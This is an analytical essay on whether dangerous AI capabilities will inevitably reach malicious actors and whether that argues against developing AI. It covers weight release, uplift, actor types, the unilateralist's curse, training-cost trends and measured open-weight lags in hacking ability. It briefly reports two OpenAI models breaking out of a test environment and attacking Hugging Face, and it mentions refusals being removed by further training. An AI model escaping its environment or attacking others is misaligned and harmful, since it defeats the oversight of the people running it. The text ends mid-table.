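# Is it inevitable that dangerous AI capabilities will reach malicious actors, and is that a reason not to develop AI?

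## The question, its terms and three conclusions drawn from it

The proliferation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of AI capabilities from the companies that first build them to more and more people, groups and states. Most people who gain access want help with ordinary work, but some users are malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that intend to use AI to harm others. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Many people expect that everything AI can do will sooner or later be available to criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

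Some people who believe that dangerous AI capabilities will inevitably reach malicious actors conclude that nobody should develop AI, or at least not its most powerful forms. Others conclude that responsible developers should build it carefully, because less careful ones will build it anyway. Still others conclude that restricting AI is wasted effort.

The belief that dangerous AI capabilities will inevitably reach malicious actors is stronger than the claim that malicious actors will use AI. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim, which Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution made in *AI risks from non-state actors*, replying to Chan that "AI could, and will, be used by criminals and other nefarious actors". The stronger claim is that every capability, including the most dangerous, will reach every kind of malicious actor. "Inevitable" can also mean anything from "certain whatever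 anyone does" to "likely unless somebody acts".

### How developers make, run and release a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and rewards the outputs it wants, which can include refusals to help with weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

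Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is a separate step. A user sends a request, a computer passes it through the weights, and an answer comes out. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do this without repeating the training. The first developer bears the great expense, and a copy carries the result. (The hardware still matters. Recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and that takes more computing power at the time of use.)

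Much therefore depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them and gives users access only through a service it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. So far, the leading closed models have been ahead of the leading open-weight ones. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 tests and has since measured smaller gaps.

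The two kinds of release differ most in what the developer can undo. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, send a fix to all users at once, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocked scientists who were using them in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. In June 2026 the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after a US government order, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It had restored both models by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

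Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw or correct every copy. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but a determined user can find another or already has one. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, also weaken. The developer cannot monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and those people can remove trained refusals by training the model a little further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the risks of open-weight models as international and irreversible. A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later.

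Users sometimes get round a closed model's refusals by rephrasing a request, and thieves may steal its weights, but the developer can still respond afterwards.

AI proliferation is more complex than diplomats have tended to assume, according to UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which outlines a project at the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Diplomats have tended to picture armed groups getting hold of autonomous weapons, but a drone and a language model spread by different routes because they require different hardware, data, skills and money. Fifteen months later, Lopez Conte (2026) judged in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy had still not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors.

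### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would substantially help someone trying to cause large-scale harm. Both "substantially" and "large-scale" need defining.

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law of September 2025 available in AGORA, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill also defined "dangerous capabilities", which legislators folded into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The statute's duties therefore depend on a foreseeable harm and the model's part in it, rather than on a capability alone.

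"Substantial" is measured by uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. A model that recites a library book gives almost no uplift. The California law includes a version of this test, since it excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Chan separates two ways AI can help an attacker. It can add speed and scale to what a skilled group already does, or it can give a group an ability it lacked. The second matters more to the fear of proliferation because it increases the number of people who could do great harm.

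One dangerous capability is breaking into well-defended computer networks. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Capability has risen quickly towards that level. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. Later, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

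In biology, an example of a dangerous capability is help with making a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A model that answers questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work, and a 2025 study by the organisation Active Site found no such benefit to novices. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is less reassuring than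 it first appeared.

### Who the malicious actors are

Malicious actors differ in their resources and in what they want, and "it will reach them" is a different claim for each type.

A lone individual has little money, few helpers and perhaps one relevant skill, and may act out of a grievance or a wish for notoriety. Such a person has the most to gain from a model that supplies missing expertise, but is also the easiest to stop, because a single missing ingredient can end the attempt.

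Criminal groups have money and, often, technical staff. They want to make money and stay in business, so they are drawn to extortion, fraud and data theft and would have no reason to start a pandemic. The cyber example therefore fits them much better than the biological one.

A terrorist group may want mass death for its own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Their aim was to bring about the end of the world, and threats of retaliation do little to deter people with that aim. The cult was limited by what it could make and spread, and AI might loosen that kind of limit.

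A hostile state has laboratories, intelligence services and trained experts. It may want to spy, to sabotage an enemy's infrastructure or to have a weapon in reserve; Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries with known biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. A state usually gains less than a novice from any one published model, and it may not need proliferation at all if it can steal the weights or train a frontier model itself. But it also has territory and a population to lose. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports the analysts' conclusion that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly cannot block a state programme, which others have to deter.

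The types overlap. Qi Haotian, writing in the collection that Chan opens, points out that models, skilled people and software tools move between states and private groups all the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people hold a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation. This argument is most convincing for a pathogen, which spreads by itself after a single release. The total damage from fraud, however, grows with the number of fraudsters, so keeping a tool from most of them would prevent most of the harm.

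### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intends and AI helps cause. Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Hendrycks and colleagues put the two under separate headings, "malicious use" and "rogue AIs", because human intention causes the first and something within the AI system causes the second. The California law likewise lists expert-level help with a weapon separately from a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

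The belief that dangerous capabilities will reach malicious actors is about misuse. Loss of control does not depend on proliferation, because even a careful developer with excellent security and no malicious customers could lose control of a system. The two dangers overlap somewhat, since a person could deliberately release an uncontrolled AI agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions on its own. But loss of control is relevant to whether misuse is a reason to stop developing AI only when an author's argument relies on it, for instance when someone opposes even careful development because the careful developer might fail.

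### Three arguments from one premise

Abstention means deciding not to develop AI, or not to develop a particular kind of AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a well-known argument for abstention in a 2000 essay.

1. Once someone develops a dangerous capability, it will sooner or later reach malicious actors.
2. Some of them will use it, and the harm will outweigh the good that the technology does.
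3. If developers abstain, the capability will not come into existence.
4. Therefore developers should abstain.

Careful development means developing AI with testing, safeguards, restricted access and readiness to stop. The case for it starts from the same place.

1. Once someone develops a dangerous capability, it will sooner or later reach malicious actors.
2. If careful developers abstain, others will develop the capability regardless.
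3. Careful developers at the frontier can reduce the harm, by slowing the spread or by equipping defenders first.
4. Therefore careful developers should go ahead.

The case against restriction also keeps the opening premise.

1. Once someone develops a dangerous capability, it will sooner or later reach malicious actors.
2. A restriction that malicious actors will eventually get round does not reduce the harm they do.
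3. Restrictions impose costs on everyone else, such as researchers and small companies that rely on open-weight models.
4. Therefore restricting AI is not worth the trouble.

The three arguments share only the premise about access, and no conclusion follows from it alone. The premise is also conditional, since it applies only once somebody has developed the capability. In conversation, people often drop this condition and say that the capability will reach malicious actors whatever anyone does. Without the condition, the case for abstention fails, because abstaining could not prevent the spread.

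Supporters of abstention and supporters of careful development seem to contradict each other about what happens when developers hold back, perhaps because they have different developers in mind. It can be true both that the capability would never exist if everyone abstained and that rivals would carry on if only one company did. The two sides disagree about whether enough developers and governments would be willing to abstain together, and for how long. The answer also depends on the scope of the abstention, since people would have to sacrifice far more to give up all AI than to give up only models above a stated level of capability.

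The case against restriction differs from the case for careful development on whether delay is useful. Suppose that a capability for breaking into networks is certain to reach criminals, but restrictions delay it for a year while hospitals and power companies repair their systems. Much of the harm would be avoidable even though access was inevitable. Anyone who accepts this can no longer claim that temporary restrictions achieve nothing, but can keep their other beliefs about proliferation. O'Hanlon holds roughly this position. He is sure that criminals will use AI and expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, but he still favours screening people who seek advanced tools for making genetic material. Qi is warier of restriction and opposes broad limits on the spread of capabilities, but he wants action against specific high-risk uses.

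A narrower objection to restriction is that the capabilities in question are already available. Anthropic made this objection when it protested against the June 2026 order, saying that the abilities that had apparently alarmed the government were "widely available from other models". Outsiders can check this claim by testing the other models, but nobody can test a prediction about what will be available "sooner or later". The objection does not imply that all restriction is pointless. In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

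The balance also depends on the type of actor. Restricting the publication of model weights may achieve little against a state that can train its own frontier model. But a lone individual who cannot train a model, steal one or fill the gaps in bad advice may give up at an obstacle that would hardly slow a state.

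## What it means to call the spread inevitable

People who call the spread of dangerous AI capabilities inevitable may mean any of four things:

- a capability will reach malicious actors whatever anyone does (the unconditional claim);
- it will reach them if someone develops it (the conditional claim);
- it will reach them given enough time (the long-run claim);
- it will reach a particular type of actor by a particular date, such as criminal groups by the end of 2027 (the dated claim).

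Anyone who makes the unconditional claim must be confident that no law, treaty or decision by a developer could make a difference. The conditional claim leaves open whether anyone will develop the capability. Nobody can refute the long-run claim by waiting, since its supporters can always ask for more time. Only the dated claim can be checked on a set day. A hospital also needs the dated claim to decide how quickly to repair its systems.

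Many people combine these claims. The arguments for abstention, for careful development and against restriction share the premise that a dangerous capability, once developed, will sooner or later reach malicious actors, which combines the conditional claim with the long-run claim. Whether spread is inevitable can also depend on the type of actor. Nuclear weapons have reached nine states since 1945 but, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group.

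### Statements from 2026

A 2026 Wired headline, "'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What", is worded like the unconditional claim, but it is about whether such models will exist, not who will get them. Other prominent statements from that year are weaker than they sound.

In June, after a US government order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that any ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while". He assumed that other frontier models were no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year. His claim depends on those estimates, which also give a rough date for the spread. He allowed that the delay might be useful if the world spent it working out what to do, but he saw no mechanism for that.

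By August, Schneier sounded closer to the unconditional claim. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that he judged a rival to the American ones. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he called all attempts at control "futile", including limits on who may use a model, export controls and a pause in research. His reasons were that most such measures apply in only one country, most do not affect models people run on their own computers, and none account for the pace of development worldwide. A global agreement would remove at least the first of these obstacles. Schneier thinks such an agreement is close to impossible at present, so his claim is conditional on a political forecast that governments will fail to cooperate.

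Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took the agencies to believe that powerful hacking capabilities can no longer be reserved for benign users. "No longer" implies that they once could be, so this claim too is about capabilities that somebody has already developed. Uren added that in June, open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert hackers, but an attacker could not simply ask one to run a whole campaign.

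Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the arrival of very powerful AI as inevitable in January, but he treats its spread as a matter of choice. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him calling the coming period "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests. In a July statement for Anthropic, he accepted that nobody can withdraw published weights, but he still argued for controls on chips, mandatory testing worldwide and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. His position is almost the reverse of the abstention argument, whose supporters think that people can prevent development but not the spread that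 follows it.

### The completion conjecture and technological determinism

Many of these statements draw on an older idea, that whatever people can invent, somebody eventually will. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated it precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" so long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". A looser version, in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, extends this to every capability that the laws of physics allow.

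Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones its results. Researchers may find an indirect route to the same capability, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might never develop a technology that was within their reach, even though research continued elsewhere. Supporters of permanent abstention from dangerous AI are hoping for the second outcome.

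The conjecture gives little support to the belief that capabilities will reach malicious actors. It has no date, and it concerns whether humanity obtains a capability, not who holds it. It would be true even if one government laboratory with perfect security obtained the capability and nobody else ever did. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

Technological determinism is the broader doctrine that technology develops along its own path, which human choices do little to alter, and that society has to adapt to the result. Rediscovery is the best evidence for it. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project, but Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even without them, the Soviets would have built their own bomb within another year or two.

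One objection is that technology's path depends on culture, money and particular people. Bostrom considers it coherent to think that, if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. Another objection is that even if the list of inventions is fixed, people choose the order in which they arrive and what to do with them. A moderate determinist can accept all this, but then has no grounds for saying that a given capability will reach a given group within, say, ten years. Frontier AI also fits the strong doctrine poorly, because a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, unlike an idea, can't come about by accident.

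### A dilemma for the abstention argument

Calling the spread inevitable means that malicious actors will get dangerous capabilities whatever anyone does, so refraining from developing AI would not prevent it. If they will get these capabilities only because somebody develops them, then refraining could prevent the spread, and it is not inevitable.

Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* makes an argument that faces this problem. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who finds it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI, and it calls for a halt to development until safety has been properly discussed. The argument is consistent if Hinton means that misuse is unavoidable once AI exists, since developing it could still be avoided.

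A simple equation makes the structure clearer. Since a capability cannot reach anyone before it exists,

chance that it reaches malicious actors = chance that someone develops it × chance that it reaches them once developed.

Restrictions on access are meant to lower the chance that a capability reaches malicious actors once it has been developed, while abstention is meant to lower the chance that it is developed at all. Someone who holds the conditional claim believes that any such capability will reach malicious actors if it is developed, so only the chance of development can be reduced. Suppose, for illustration, that an international agreement cut that chance from 90% to 50%. The chance that malicious actors get the capability would also fall from 90% to 50%.

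The dilemma therefore defeats only those supporters of abstention who also claim that the spread is unconditionally inevitable. The others have to show that development is easier to prevent than spread. This is harder than it may look, because some of the same obstacles make both hard to prevent. Schneier lists pausing research alongside limiting users.

A reasonable reply is that training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, while copying a finished one takes only a download. Amodei relies on this difference when he argues for chip controls, saying that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He wants to keep one country behind rather than stop everyone, but a supporter of abstention could use the same reasoning. The argument would be weaker if training became cheap.

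### Reasons to hold back from something unstoppable

Suppose that a capability really will reach malicious actors whatever any developer or government does. There might still be reasons to hold back.

Delay is the most practical of them. Bostrom argues that even if people are certain to develop every possible technology, it matters when they do so and in what order. Ideally, protection arrives before the danger or, failing that, soon after it. The corresponding policy, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He concedes that delay does not solve the problem where protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction. Amodei fears this is true of biology, where he thinks capable models might quickly help turn viruses into weapons while defences would take years to put in place. The case for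 delay supports developing a capability later rather than never, so supporters of careful development can appeal to it too.

Holding back might also mean that fewer people get the capability. That would help against fraud, but Bostrom explains why it would do little against weapons that could devastate civilisation. Nobody knows how many people would have to use such a weapon to cause that much damage, and the number might be anything from one to 100,000. If it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), halving the number of willing users has about a 6% chance of preventing disaster, because the number required would have to lie between the new total and the old one. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

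A different kind of reason is the refusal to take part in a wrong that one cannot stop. An engineer may decline to build a weapon knowing that a colleague will build it instead. Inevitability does not touch this reason, because it concerns the engineer's conduct and not the outcome. But it needs a separate argument that developing the capability is wrong in itself, and it offers nothing to the eventual victims. (Whether "someone else will do it" excuses taking part is a further moral question.)

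### Why many developers make release likely

A release can be almost certain even when no single developer is likely to be responsible for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each have a 5% chance per year of releasing some dangerous capability. The chance that all 20 hold back for a year is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one release. With *n* developers, each with a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one release within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

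| Developers | Yearly chance for each | At least one release within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 37% | 79% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 26% |

If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of a release per year, a release within three years is close to inevitable in the everyday sense. With three developers, it is less likely than not. Cutting the annual chance to 1% for all 20 developers has nearly the same effect as reducing their number to three.

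Multiplying the chances is correct only if the developers decide independently of one another. Real developers share laws, research findings and rivals. If all 20 always made the same decision, perhaps because one rule bound them all, the group's yearly chance would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. Rivalry could instead raise the chance, if developers released early because they expected others to.

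The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If three developers each start with a 5% yearly chance of releasing the capability, and that chance halves every year, the probability that any of them ever releases it is only about 26%. The long-run claim therefore depends on the yearly risk not falling quickly. Separately, not every release gives the capability to every malicious actor, and thieves may obtain one that nobody released.

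### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no developer is greedy or reckless, one of them may still release something harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want the common good and can each act alone. Each member independently estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each member has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

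Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four members and about 97% with 20. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though the group's average judgement may be excellent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm, when many others could have done the same and had not.

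Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, hold a vote, or hold their own estimates to a higher standard before relying on them. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 1, whereas a sole decision-maker would need only an estimate above zero. One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy their peers, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

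The unilateralist's curse is weaker if people take it into account, as the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows. In its example, each researcher in a group must decide whether to write a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper, and the others' silence would suggest that they judged it harmful. But if everyone reasoned this way and stayed silent whatever their own impression, their silence would not be evidence of harm. The stable solution is for researchers who think the paper beneficial to write it only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time if there are 15 researchers whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then appear in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong in less than 2% of cases.

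In practice, institutions often stop one actor from going ahead over others' objections. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that a single city would start altering the world's climate over everyone else's objections, however cheap that became. He expects the curse to be worst for rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits the theory closely, since one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it.

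The mathematics can also be a reason not to abstain. If a treaty takes effect only after every party ratifies it, one party that wrongly thinks it is harmful can block it for everyone.

### Can the belief bring itself about?

A developer who is sure that rivals will release a capability anyway sees little to gain from holding it back. Suppose this belief raised the yearly chance of release for each of three developers from 5% to 20%. The chance of at least one release in a year would rise from 14% to 49%. A release would then seem to confirm the prediction, even though belief in the prediction had made it more likely.

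Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

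Amodei has described the belief that AI will inevitably end in doom as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet in the same January essay he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei did not discuss building the capacity to slow down in case it was needed. If enough people in Amodei's position regard slowing down as hopeless, nobody will build that capacity, and slowing down will be hopeless. Schneier's doubts about global regulation could come true in the same way if governments shared them and never began to negotiate. Amodei did write, in the January essay and again in July, that limited cooperation with China against AI-made biological weapons might be possible because it would serve China's interests too.

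If only two or three developers have a capability, believing that its spread is inevitable can affect whether it spreads, because that depends partly on what those developers and their governments decide. The belief makes no difference once a model's weights are public, because anyone can already download them.

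## How a capability gets from the first developer to malicious actors

Even if every developer kept its models' weights private, each capability would become easier for others to reproduce over time, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report these figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and use a simple mathematical model to work out who benefits from such savings, and in what order.

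### Cheaper training and its two effects

In this model, a developer turns money into performance in two steps. It spends *i* dollars on computing, and the price and speed of chips determine how many arithmetic operations the money buys. Its training methods then determine how well an AI model trained with that many operations performs. In symbols:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *p* is performance, f_h is hardware price performance (operations per dollar) and f_a is algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a given number of operations yields). Performance can be measured directly, for example by how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working software. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

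Hardware performance per dollar (f_h) and the efficiency of algorithms (f_a) both improve over time. The computing performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that developers get more performance for the same money each year, which helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

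Suppose a capability appears only above a certain level of performance, and a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and a hobbyist each keep their training budget fixed. At first none of them can reach that level. As training becomes more efficient, the large company gets there first because it spends the most, followed by the medium-sized firm and then the hobbyist. By the time the others get there, the large company's newest models can do far more. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order.

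The large company's lead does not protect anyone by itself, because a criminal only needs a model good enough to break into a particular network. If the company tests a model poorly, users may also discover a dangerous capability before it does, and some of those users may be malicious.

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions and then drop them. One is that each developer's spending stays constant, but the leaders' spending has grown much faster than everyone else's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which lengthens the leading developers' lead. Another assumption is that everyone shares in each improvement, but developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.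 Unpublished methods now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies, so the access effect is slower than it would be if everyone published.

The remaining assumption, that people can use only the models they train themselves, is the least realistic of the three. Without it, capabilities spread much faster.

### What reproducing a model costs after one, two and three years

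Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing to train the first model with some dangerous capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become roughly six times as efficient each year. If that rate holds, and chips double in value for money every two years (a factor of about 1.41 per year), the cost of reproducing the model falls by a factor of 6 × 1.41, or about 8.5, every year.

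| Years after the first model | Cost if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Cost if they improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $12 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $1.4 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $0.16 million | $4.4 million |

The twofold column uses the bottom of the range of 2 to 6 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study. A group with $1 million could afford to reproduce the model after about two years and two months at the faster rate, or nearly four and a half years at the slower one. Meanwhile, at the faster rate, the original developer, if it still spends $100 million, can buy after one year what would have cost about $850 million at the start.

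These figures cover only the computing for one successful training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. The imitator also has to know the improved methods, which the leaders may be keeping secret. An average rate of progress across many tasks may also be wrong for a particular capability.

Estimates of how fast the cost of running a trained model falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one finding that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It cites another that the cost of solving problems on one mathematics test fell only about threefold a year.

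Someone who downloads a model or opens an account pays only the running cost. The training cost in the table applies to people who have to build the model themselves, so it usually far overstates what a criminal would pay for access.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that falling costs make some policy aims realistic and others nearly hopeless. A government that targets the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, has to keep track of a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Targeting a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack the American power grid, means watching more and more people, because that capability gets cheaper to reach every year.

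Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not changed in this way, but Toner writes that an AI task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that on several measures of general ability, the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

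Preventing misuse means keeping a fixed level of capability away from malicious actors, and Toner concludes that trying to indefinitely stop such a capability from spreading would be ineffective and invasive. Chip export controls, for example, might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but not who can put eight in a basement. She does favour delaying the spread, because that lengthens the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time people have to prepare.

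Some people object that defenders can use frontier models against attackers who have weaker ones. Attackers would then need to keep up with the frontier, because no fixed level of capability would be enough for long. Toner thinks this defense can work to some extent in some cases.

### Measurements of the lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly a capability spreads. Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the most detailed measurements of this lag.

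In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest, while the eight hardest required a specialist with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including the one that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to take over, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

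AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few networks. When a model gets stuck halfway, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The networks had no defenders, and AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for best performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so these results can't be used to estimate how quickly AI help with making a pathogen would spread.

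Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the latest frontier models. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on average and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target through 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 through none. But Kimi K3 did take over the 32-step network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

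Epoch AI combines the results of many hacking benchmarks into a single index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used this index to look up when closed models had first reached the score of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results from three new networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Claude Mythos 5 dated from June.

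Other measurements cover general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on one index to when the open-weight model was released. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

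| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
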